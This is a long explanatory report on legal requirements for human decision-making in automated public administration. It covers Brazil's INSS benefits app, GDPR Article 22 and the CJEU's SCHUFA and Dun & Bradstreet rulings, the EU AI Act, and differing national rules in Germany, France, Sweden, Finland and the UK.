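# International commitments to keep humans deciding in public administration

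## What is a human-decision requirement, and why might governments coordinate one?

A human-decision requirement is a rule that a person must make, approve or be able to review a government decision about someone, such as whether to grant a pension, a visa or a tax refund. These rules matter more as public authorities hand this work to software. Lawyers call a decision solely automated when software determines the outcome and no person plays a meaningful part. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The Council of Europe addressed the same concern in a 2024 treaty on AI, as did the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in its 2019 principles.

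In early 2025 Josélia de Brito, a 55-year-old former sugarcane worker in Brazil, applied for her retirement pension through Meu INSS, the app of the National Social Security Institute (INSS). She cannot read, so her daughter filed the claim. The software instantly refused the claim because it had identified her as a man. According to Rest of World's *Brazil’s AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025), claimants must appeal through the same app and wait 278 days on average for an answer. De Brito got her pension the following month, but only because she knew someone at the national farm workers' confederation. Her case went straight to INSS directors, who found and corrected the mistake.

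People did decide de Brito's case in the end. She reached them quickly through a personal contact, which most claimants don't have.

### The forms human involvement can take

Under *prior approval*, a person must confirm the machine's output before it takes effect. An official would have seen the refusal before de Brito did, and might have noticed that the file listed a woman named Josélia as male.

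Under *later review*, a person re-examines a decision after it was made, usually because the individual affected asks. Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, distinguishes the power to override a decision afterwards from the power to approve a recommendation before it takes effect. Later review costs far less because officials open only the files that people complain about, but its reliance on complaints is also a weakness. Nicolás and Sampaio (2024), in *Balancing efficiency and public interest*, used reports by Brazil's state auditors to study the INSS system. In 2022 the software refused more than 800,000 claims, and claimants appealed against 50,464 automatic decisions, or roughly 6%. Many of the other refusals were surely correct, but an appeal process that runs through an app will tend to miss the people who found the app hardest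 to use.

Some rules offer *the option of dealing with a person*. Amoroso notes that early drafts of the Council of Europe treaty would have had authorities provide this option "where appropriate", in addition to the AI system or instead of it. Its usefulness depends on what that person can do. Callers to INSS's free telephone line can reach a human attendant. The attendant can explain the form but cannot take a claim because, as Nicolás and Sampaio point out, people can apply for benefits only through the app or the website.

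An auditor or regulator can also provide *supervision of the whole system*. Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General, the federal government's internal auditor, looked into why INSS was refusing so many women maternity pay. The form had a yes-or-no question about leave from work, which applicants could take to mean leaving for good. Anyone who answered "no" was refused automatically. Refusals on that ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, and the software issued 51,883 of them. The auditors spotted the problem by looking at the totals, whereas an official checking one file at a time might never have noticed it.

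An auditor checks whether the system works properly across thousands of claims and can press the agency to reword a question. But she does not look at one applicant's circumstances and decide whether to pay that applicant, so the audit should not count as human decision-making. If a woman is refused because she misread the question, the refusal stands until somebody with authority over her claim reopens it. Amoroso makes the same distinction in discussing the Council of Europe treaty, where the "oversight" that Article 8 requires covers audits, review boards and supervisory authorities. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person reviewing, validating or overruling individual outputs. He also rejects the argument that a system is under human control because humans programmed it. He argues that good design may be necessary, but officials must keep the power to intervene while the system is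 running.

Governments can combine these forms or confine them to certain cases. INSS already sends claims involving hazardous work, teaching careers or disability to its staff, because the software can't do the calculations. Under any of these forms, a reviewer who confirms whatever is on the screen provides only nominal review, meaning that a person is involved on paper but changes no outcomes.

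### The case for keeping a person in the decision

For someone whose claim has been refused, the most immediate reason to require a human decision is contestability, the ability to challenge the result. The Council of Europe's summary of the 2024 treaty lists a duty to give people information "sufficient to enable people concerned to challenge the decision". Brazil's system often issued refusals without the extract from the national employment and contributions register on which the software had relied, and Nicolás and Sampaio conclude that citizens had no way to contest them. An official can at least hear an explanation that doesn't fit on the form. But a reviewer who can't see why the software refused a claim is not much better placed than the claimant, so human review needs disclosure alongside it.

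Accountability is a related reason. An official who signs a refusal can be asked to justify it, and a superior or a court can hold her to her answer. When software makes the decision, responsibility tends to be spread so widely that nobody is accountable. The Comptroller General found no clear structure in charge of automation at INSS. Of the agency's 19,510 staff, twelve worked directly or indirectly on the automated decisions, and a single civil servant assessed the improvements that colleagues requested.

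People can also catch errors. Brazil's Federal Court of Auditors found incomplete, invalid or inconsistent information in more than 24 million entries in the register that feeds the INSS software. Amoroso argues more broadly that AI systems fail in ways people don't, because they detect statistical patterns without grasping what the data mean. He calls human oversight irreplaceable "at present". De Brito was refused for a simpler reason, which was that one field in a record was wrong. Of the arguments for human decisions, this one about errors is the one that progress in AI could weaken most. The arguments from contestability and accountability are less vulnerable, since neither depends on the official being more accurate than the machine.

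The last main reason is democratic control, which a Spanish case illustrates. In 2018 some households had to reapply for a subsidy on their electricity bills, and government software called BOSCO decided who qualified. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* describes what Civio, a Madrid non-profit, learned from rejected applicants. A widowed pensioner could be entitled to the subsidy because of her status even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO automatically discarded applications like hers if she had applied under the means test. Over half a million applicants were refused, though nobody knows how many of those refusals the software got wrong. If Civio was right, BOSCO was applying a rule that was narrower than the one in force and that no legislature had voted for.

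Civio asked for the source code, and the government refused. After seven years of appeals, Spain's Supreme Court ordered its release in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). The judges treated transparency as inseparable from democratic accountability, according to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), the winning side's account. Disclosure is a different remedy from putting an official in charge of each application, and anyone who cares mainly about democratic control could reasonably prefer published code to a human reviewer.

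### The case against

Human review is expensive. INSS receives more than 700,000 new applications a month, or about 36 for every employee, including those who never handle claims. The staff union says the agency would need at least 30,000 civil servants to cope with the backlog. A government that required a person to approve every decision in advance would have to pay for enough staff or let the queue grow.

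Delays also harm applicants. About two million requests were pending when INSS added AI to its app in 2018. By December 2022 the software was deciding 45% of applications, up from 2% in January 2021, and INSS reported granting some death pensions within 12 hours. That speed matters a great deal to a bereaved family with no other income. Claimants in other countries are frustrated too. The OECD's *Scaling AI Infrastructure Data Capacity Building and AI Chatbots for Social Protection* (2026) reports survey data from 27 countries in which, on average, only 31% of people feel they could easily get public benefits if they needed them, and just 28% expect applying to be simple and quick. Even de Brito welcomed the app at first, because the nearest INSS office was four hours away by bus.

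Officials also get things wrong. Amoroso, who favours human oversight, grants that people act on bias, fatigue and misinformation, and sometimes in bad faith. Two officials can read the same file and reach opposite results. An INSS spokesperson told Rest of World that automation "does not work in an arbitrary manner" and applies the same standards as conventional analysis. De Brito's case gives this argument some support, since the help she got was arbitrary. Directors fixed her claim because of her contacts, and someone with the same error in their record but no contacts would have gone on waiting. But consistency helps only when the rule is right. The maternity form was consistent, and it produced tens of thousands of refusals.

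One compromise is to let software approve claims and have people handle the refusals, or at least the complicated ones. Edjane Rodrigues of the farm workers' confederation wants something close to this for rural workers, whose paperwork often doesn't fit the system. It would spare officials the easy cases, but it would miss an error that Nicolás and Sampaio describe, where the software can grant a pension and set it too low. The claimant sees an approval and often doesn't realize that anything is wrong.

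### Who makes these rules, and how far they bind

The European Union's institutions can make law for all 27 member states. Their strongest instrument is the regulation, which applies directly in every state without national parliaments having to pass it. The GDPR is a regulation, but it leaves national lawmakers some room to set their own rules on automated decisions.

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries, the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. (The European Council and the Council of the European Union are both EU bodies.) The Council of Europe works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the European Court of Human Rights is its court. It cannot legislate for its members. It drafts treaties, which bind only those that agree to be bound. Countries outside Europe can join some of these treaties, and the United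 States, Canada and Japan took part in the talks on AI.

That AI treaty is a framework convention, which sets out general principles and leaves much of the detail to later agreements or to each country. Its text refers to the convention's "framework character" and allows further instruments to supplement it (Council of Europe, 2024). The accompanying Explanatory Report gives governments "a certain margin of flexibility" in carrying out the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). They may pass new laws, rely on existing ones, or use administrative measures. Two countries could therefore both comply and still treat a claimant like de Brito quite differently.

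The OECD is an economic organisation whose members are mostly wealthy market democracies, including the United States, Japan and many EU states. It gathers data, compares policies and issues standards. Its AI Principles are a recommendation, which creates no legal duty but carries political weight, because a government that ignores it may face awkward questions from other members.

Signing a treaty is often confused with ratifying it. A government that signs declares its support and its intention to move towards ratification. Ratification is the later, formal consent to be bound, usually after a vote in parliament, and it turns a signatory into a party. Parties do not have to carry out the treaty's obligations until it enters into force. The EU signed the AI convention in September 2024, and the European Parliament gave its consent in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European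 Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) wrongly describes this as consent to the signature, which had taken place well over a year earlier. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

According to the Council of Europe, the convention enters into force about three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, but only the EU had ratified, so the treaty was not yet in force. The EU doesn't count towards the three because it is not a member state.

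### The coordination question

A government can adopt a human-decision requirement by itself, and several have. But if one country pays officials to check its automated refusals while a rival lets the software run unchecked, the rival spends less and answers sooner. The first government may start to wonder what it is losing relative to its rivals, a loss known as the competitive penalty. The penalty may be large, small or, in some areas of administration, mostly imaginary, but a government can act on the fear of it either way. If enough governments do, each could remove people from decisions that all of them would have preferred to leave to humans. One possible way out is a shared commitment, a promise among several states, binding or not, to keep the same requirement. Such a promise might remove the penalty, or it might only shift the advantage to the countries that stay out.

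## What does EU law require when a public authority automates a decision?

Suppose a tenant applies to her city for housing benefit. Software compares her income with the limit and refuses the application within seconds, without any official looking at it. If the city is in the EU, the main rule on whether it may do this is Article 22 of the GDPR. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, had its first chance to interpret the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, more than five years after the GDPR took effect.

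### The rule in Article 22(1)

Everyone has the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to the CJEU, this right applies only if there is a decision, automated processing alone produced it, and its effect is serious enough.

The tenant's case meets all of them. The refusal is a decision, and the software reached it alone. The refusal also has a legal effect, because it denies her money that the law grants to people who qualify. Guidelines that the EU's national data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give the denial of housing benefit as an example of such a legal effect.

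"Similarly significant" covers decisions that seriously affect someone's life without changing their legal position. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A public equivalent might be software that puts a family at the bottom of the waiting list for a council flat. The family may have had no legal right to a flat, but it could now wait years for one. An automatic reminder about a missing form is almost certainly not significant enough.

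The CJEU read the "right not to be subject" as "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if the tenant does not invoke it. If no exception covers the city's software, the city breaks the law every time it sends one of these refusals, even if the tenant never complains and even if her income really was too high. This helps people who would struggle to appeal, as Josélia de Brito would have in Brazil without her contacts.

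### The exception that governments can use

Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, when she has given explicit consent, or when EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down "suitable measures" to protect her rights.

A benefit claim isn't a contract, so the city can't rely on the contract exception. Consent is unlikely to work either, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given, and a tenant who needs the rent money can't really say no to the office that pays it. That leaves authorisation by law, which most automated administration in the EU has to rely on. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as possible uses. Article 22 is therefore not a general ban on automated administration. A parliament can let software refuse housing benefit if it passes a law that says so and adds safeguards,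 which it has some freedom to choose.

Lawyers can argue about how much freedom Article 22 of the GDPR gives legislatures to authorise automated decisions. Article 22(3) entitles people, at a minimum, to human intervention, a chance to give their side and a way to challenge the outcome, but it covers only decisions based on a contract or on consent. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 requires "suitable measures" and does not mention human intervention. Read literally, it guarantees human intervention to a customer whom an algorithm refuses a phone contract, but not to a tenant whom an algorithm refuses housing benefit. This difference can be defended on the grounds that a legislature has debated the authorising law and that people can usually take a public authority to court. However, a lawsuit is a poor substitute for having an official review the case.

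In SCHUFA, the CJEU narrowed the gap by stating that the safeguards in an authorising law include "at least the right for the data subject to obtain human intervention", along with the rights to give her view and to challenge the decision. It relied on recital 71, which attaches those rights to automated decisions "in any case". A government could still argue that its law need not guarantee these rights, because the court's formal ruling covers only Article 22(1), the dispute involved a private company, and a recital is not binding on its own. That argument would be risky, since the CJEU would have the final say.

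Even as the CJEU interprets it, EU law requires only that a human review the decision afterwards if the tenant asks. A parliament that wants a human to approve decisions before they take effect must write that into law.

The CJEU held that automated decisions authorised by law must still comply with the GDPR's general principles, including accuracy and the duty to use no more data than necessary. If the city's records overstated the tenant's income, a statute permitting automated refusals would not excuse the mistake. Separately, Article 23 allows EU or national law to restrict the rights in Articles 12 to 22, including Article 22, for certain public purposes such as taxation and social security. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of fundamental rights.

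Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. Solely automated decisions may not rely on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable protections in place. If a housing benefit scheme pays more to disabled tenants, the software has to process health data, and a law that only authorises automated decisions may not be enough. The city could avoid the problem by having its staff decide those claims.

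### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

The city might also try dividing the work, so that one office's software rates the applicants and people in another office issue the refusals. The SCHUFA case concerned a similar arrangement between private companies.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores consumers on how likely they are to pay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. One lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked the company for the data it held and wanted it to erase entries that she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It kept the factors and their weights to itself as a trade secret, and it added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to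 the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22. (National courts refer questions of EU law to the CJEU, which interprets the law and leaves them to settle the case.)

The CJEU held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges read the word "decision" broadly and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. They were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score was calculated. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it.

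The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores and not their production. Similarly, a law that lets public officials consider a computer-generated risk rating may not authorise producing the rating if it settles nearly every case. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner observed that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do the preparatory work for somebody else's decision.

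In the SCHUFA judgment, a low score that nearly always led to refusal was enough for Article 22 to apply, but it is unclear whether one that led to refusal 70% of the time would be. The CJEU did not examine what a lender's staff did with the scores. SCHUFA's software produced them without human help, so the court did not have to decide how much human involvement would take a decision outside Article 22.

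### The right to an explanation

People need to know why an authority refused them before they can contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people who face solely automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right applies whichever Article 22 exception the authority relies on, including authorisation by national law. The CJEU explained what the article requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

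A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet sent CK suggested that her credit was very good. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the assessment, and in 2019 a federal court agreed that it had not said enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the company had done its duty, although it had told CK nothing new, so she went back to court.

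According to the CJEU, CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The company could not excuse itself by saying that its system was too complicated to explain. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result.

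The city could tell the tenant in one sentence that it had put her income at €1,460 a month, that the limit was €1,400, and that she would have qualified with €60 less. Most people would find this far more useful than the source code. She might also see from the income figure that the city had counted a one-off payment from her employer as regular wages.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the details were a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this argument must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the competing interests in that case. It also found that an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. So a city can't refuse the tenant an explanation merely because its supplier's contract describes the software as confidential. Unlike Civio in Spain, she can't demand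 the program's code, only an explanation of how the system handled her own data, which she can use without being a programmer.

Companies have resisted disclosure, and almost three years after OQ's case, German consumers were still in court over how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that in October 2026 the court held that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data. The court also found that six appeal courts had demanded too much proof from consumers, and it sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, places the dispute in the context of three earlier CJEU judgments, from 2023 and 2025, that limited what credit agencies may do with personal data and strengthened people's rights of access.

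Another Austrian case could clarify how small an effect can be and still count as significant. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) describes a consumer association's lawsuit against an online shop that automatically withheld options such as paying in instalments from customers with poor credit ratings. Austria's Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether this is automated decision-making under the GDPR. The answer would matter, for example, to a tax office whose software decides who may pay a bill in instalments.

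### An official who confirms 300 cases a day

Now suppose the city assigns an official to confirm each refusal before it goes out. If she handles 300 cases in an eight-hour day with no breaks, she has 96 seconds for each tenant.

Formally, this is prior approval. If the law accepts that approval as genuine, the refusals are no longer solely automated and Article 22 stops applying. The city then needs no authorising law, and the tenant loses any right under Article 22 to have a person review her case, along with her claim to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The city therefore has a lot to gain from describing its official as the decision-maker, although national administrative law may still give the tenant reasons and an appeal.

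Regulators read "solely" in Article 22 to mean without meaningful human involvement, though the word "meaningful" doesn't appear there. A decision therefore still falls under the article if the person involved adds nothing to it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines an automated decision in the same way, as one taken "without meaningful human involvement". The 2018 guidelines give the fullest account of this requirement. They don't bind courts, though the CJEU drew on them in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A token gesture does not count, and neither does human involvement that an organisation fabricates to escape the rule.

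An organisation chart won't show whether the official passes the test. She lacks real authority if she can confirm a refusal with one click but needs her manager's permission to reverse it. She lacks competence if nobody has taught her the housing benefit rules or told her where the software tends to go wrong. She can't consider the relevant data if her screen shows a name, a result and a button but not the employer's letter about the one-off payment.

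Ninety-six seconds may be enough to confirm that an applicant lives outside the city, but it is far too little to work out whether a waiter's irregular tips should count as income. So the figure of 300 doesn't prove by itself that the review is nominal, but it is strong evidence of that unless nearly all of the cases are very simple.

Her record of reversals is weak evidence of how carefully she reviews cases. If she overturns two refusals in 300, she may be approving whatever the software recommends, or the software may be very good. The city could find out by having someone else decide a sample of the same cases from scratch, without seeing the software's answers, and comparing the results. The GDPR gives the city a reason to collect such evidence, because it requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. If the tenant challenged the refusal, the city would need more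 evidence than the official's name on the letter.

The SCHUFA judgment makes the city's position even harder. The test in the guidelines is what the reviewer does, whereas the CJEU considered how closely the outcome followed the score. A diligent official who agreed with accurate software in 98% of cases would satisfy the guidelines, but someone could argue that she "draws strongly" on its output. The CJEU has not dealt with this conflict. The most sensible answer is probably that an official who carefully checks the output against the original documents does not draw strongly on it. SCHUFA's customers could not check scores this way because they generally didn't know how the company had reached them.

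If the official's role is only nominal, the city is still making solely automated decisions and needs a law that authorises them. The CJEU expects such a law to provide for human intervention. The official's 96 seconds would not count as that, so the tenant could still ask for somebody to review her case properly.

The penalties can be large. *Uber's €825 Million GDPR Fine* (Duman, 2026) reports that Uber was fined for deactivating drivers automatically without human review. A city may not face a fine, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether its regulator can fine public authorities, but the regulator can still order the city to stop automating decisions this way.

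### Policing and national security

When police investigate crime, they come under Directive 2016/680 instead of Article 22. Member states had to write the directive into their own laws. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The directive therefore spells out for crime suspects a guarantee that benefit claimants have only through the CJEU's interpretation.

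Both sets of rules could apply to the tenant's case. The GDPR applies if the city's software flags her application as suspicious and the benefits office stops her payments. If the police then open a fraud investigation, the directive governs what they do with her data.

Neither applies to national security, because the EU treaties leave it to the member states. An intelligence agency that let an algorithm decide who gets a security clearance would have to comply with national law and human rights treaties. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

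### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act is the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, many of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes AI that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's text with this year's changes marked.

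The software that assesses the tenant may not count as AI under the AI Act. The Act does not cover a program that only compares her income with a limit, because people wrote the rules it follows. The Act would cover a model that had learned from past cases to predict which applicants understate their income. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to both.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, not trusting it too much, and overriding its output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, in this case the city, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* and on artificialintelligenceact.eu. An official with 96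 seconds per case could reasonably argue that she lacks that support. The city must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist with decisions about them.

Under Article 27, public authorities must assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment covers who could suffer harm, how human oversight will work, and what the authority will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The 2026 amendments let authorities reuse parts of the similar assessment they already carry out under the GDPR.

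None of these articles requires a person to approve each refusal. The AI Act comes closest in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. For housing benefit, the city could comply with the AI Act by having trained staff monitor the system and step in where necessary. That would not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, which the AI Act expressly leaves unaffected.

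When an official's genuine involvement in a decision takes a tenant's case outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the AI Act would restore some of the protection she loses. Its duties apply even to systems that only assist a decision-maker, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in a decision that harmed them. Courts have not yet settled how far this right goes. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a dispute over an unpaid phone bill in which a Bulgarian court sent the CJEU 17 questions, some about Article 86 and human review.

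Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than a month beforehand the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed Articles 14, 26 and 27 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement bodies. Article 86 was not postponed, but its effect before December 2027 is uncertain because it depends on the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and those rules don't apply until then.

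Systems in service before 2 December 2027 have a grace period, and the new duties generally apply to them only once their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they have not been altered. The European Union has clarified that the grace period covers a product model, not each copy, so a city that installs a system in 2028 can benefit if another customer was using the same unchanged product before the cut-off. AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as those for visas and asylum, have until 31 December 2030, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows.

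Until then, the city's main duty under the AI Act towards the official who confirms its refusals is in Article 4, on AI literacy. The 2026 amendments weakened that duty too, so the city must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI but does not have to guarantee that any of them reach a particular level.

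## Have governments under the same rule kept the same practice?

Agreeing on a text has not been enough to make EU member states keep humans in public decisions to the same degree, even though few shared commitments are stronger than Article 22. It has applied throughout the EU since May 2018, one court interprets it for all member states, and national regulators can act against organisations that ignore it. Yet the tenant whose housing benefit claim the software refused would find different rules in Germany, France, Sweden and Finland.

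Article 22(2)(b) lets each national legislature choose which decisions software may take alone, as long as the legislature adds safeguards, so these countries can differ without breaking EU law. Comparing them therefore shows how governments use the freedom that a commitment leaves them.

### Which decisions software may take alone

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if another legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An official has discretion when the law lets her choose what to do once the facts are settled, such as whether to waive a fee. She has a margin of assessment when the law leaves her to judge whether a vague term applies, such as whether a candidate is "suitable" for a civil service post. Registering a car online involves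 neither, and German road traffic law allows software to do it without an official.

Section 35a would not cover the tenant, though. Housing benefit belongs to Germany's social code, which has its own provision on automation. That provision doesn't mention discretion and allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Tax law has a similar rule, and a taxpayer can have an official handle the return by writing an explanation in a free-text field. Section 35a is also an ordinary statute, so the federal parliament could authorise automated discretionary decisions in a later law.

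Finland's law took effect in May 2023. Finnish authorities must work out in advance which cases need individual consideration, and software may not decide those alone. But the software can complete the decision if an official has dealt with the part that needs judgement. For example, an official could decide whether a waiter's irregular tips count as income and leave the calculation to the software. The software must also follow rules that people wrote beforehand, which excludes a model that has learned its own rules from past cases.

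France has no general ban on automating discretionary decisions. In 2018 its parliament gave authorities wide permission to automate decisions about individuals, and senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French legislation. The Council upheld the law, partly because the software would apply rules and criteria that the authority had set in advance. It also ruled that authorities could not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and validation.

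A model that engineers train once and then freeze might satisfy that ruling, because it no longer revises anything. It could still fail another French requirement, that the authority understand the system well enough to explain in detail how it treated the person concerned. If trade secrets prevent the authority from disclosing how the algorithm works, it can't let the algorithm decide alone. French law also bars solely automated administrative decisions from using sensitive data altogether, which is stricter than Article 22(4) of the GDPR. An official would therefore have to be involved in deciding on a supplement for disabled tenants, since the decision would use health data.

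Sweden restricts automated decisions the least. Under section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, one official can make a decision, several can make it together, or it can be automated. An authority needs no further law to automate decisions, and the section makes no exception for those that require discretion. Difficult cases have probably stayed with Swedish officials because programs to decide them were hard to write, and AI is making that much easier.

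### Who looks at a refusal again

The French tenant has the clearest right to later review. The authority must state in its refusal that an algorithm produced it, or the refusal is void. If she appeals to the authority, it may not decide the appeal by software alone.

Finland gives a claimant much the same protection. Software may refuse her claim only if she can ask, free of charge, for the decision to be corrected, and a person must deal with that request. The authority must also tell her that the decision was automated. The law doesn't require a free correction procedure when the software grants everything she asked for, since she has nothing to complain about. This is close to the compromise that Brazil's farm workers wanted, with machines approving claims and people handling refusals, except that in Finland a person gets involved only after the software has refused the claim, and only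 if the claimant asks.

In Germany the tenant can usually file an objection within a month, which forces the authority to reconsider before the dispute reaches a court. Several German states have abolished that step for many kinds of decision, so people there must sue. German law also requires an authority that automates a decision to consider, before deciding, relevant facts that the applicant supplies and the software would otherwise miss. The provision doesn't explicitly require a human to do this, but a program that can only process numbers could not comply without one.

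A Swedish claimant can appeal to an administrative court, and the authority must change a decision that is clearly wrong in an important respect if it can do so quickly and simply, but the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't guarantee that a human will reconsider the decision. In SCHUFA, the CJEU called for a right to human intervention, so the Swedish system looks like the most vulnerable of the four. Sweden could argue that its appeal rules together are good enough, but nobody has yet put that argument to the CJEU.

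The common rule has produced something like a common minimum, that a refused claimant should be able to get her case looked at again, but no agreement about which decisions need a person in the first place. This comparison covers what the law allows authorities to do, and their practice may differ. A country with a permissive law and cautious agencies could easily automate less than a country with a strict law whose agencies automate everything it allows.

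### Britain changes the rule

The UK was bound by Article 22 as an EU member and kept the article in domestic law when it left. In 2021 a government task force looking for regulatory gains from Brexit recommended abolishing the article, arguing that it made automating routine work with AI expensive and impractical. The government consulted on the proposal, and most people who addressed it were opposed. Ministers dropped the proposal the following year.

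The reform that eventually passed, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026, a milder change than abolition. Rijo writes that the UK "went in the opposite direction from the EU default", because it now allows significant automated decisions, with safeguards, unless they involve sensitive data. A British council still needs a legal power to run its benefit scheme, but no longer needs a law that specifically permits software to refuse claims.

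The safeguards are fairly good on paper. The council must tell the tenant about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. These duties apply to public authorities as well as companies. On this point the British text is more explicit than Article 22 of the GDPR. Britain made it easier to take decisions without an official but kept human review of those decisions.

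A less visible change in the 2025 Act could matter more. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and it lets ministers specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. A minister could in principle use this power to declare that an official who spends 96 seconds on each refusal is meaningfully involved. The safeguards would then no longer apply to those decisions, and nominal review would be lawful.

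The government openly made an economic case for the Act. When it introduced the bill in October 2024, it predicted a £10 billion boost to the economy over ten years. That figure covered the whole bill, including digital identity and a map of underground pipes and cables, so we can learn almost nothing from it about what the change to automated decisions was worth.

The EU had some leverage to restrain these changes. Personal data flows freely from the EU to Britain because the European Commission has decided that British law protects it adequately, meaning to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. Without that decision, thousands of companies would need separate legal arrangements for their data transfers. The original decision was due to expire in June 2025. The Commission extended it by six months to examine the new Act, and in December 2025 renewed it until December 2031.

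The British government had repeatedly promised to protect this arrangement, which may help explain why the right to human intervention survived. The hostile response to the 2021 consultation could also explain it.

The public record fits both explanations. The renewal does show that the EU would accept a different rule from an outsider as long as the safeguards stayed roughly equivalent.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

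The EU has also been reconsidering its own text. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* quotes the reason given as "the urgency of restoring Europe's competitiveness". The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that such a decision is allowed, but only in the three situations the article already lists.

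AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from a general ban. This slightly overstates the change, because "only where" still forbids everything outside the three exceptions. But the wording could influence judges, who tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and would have less reason to do so if the law began with a permission.

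The Commission's proposal also eased the contract exception by letting a company automate a decision that a contract requires, even if a human could make it.

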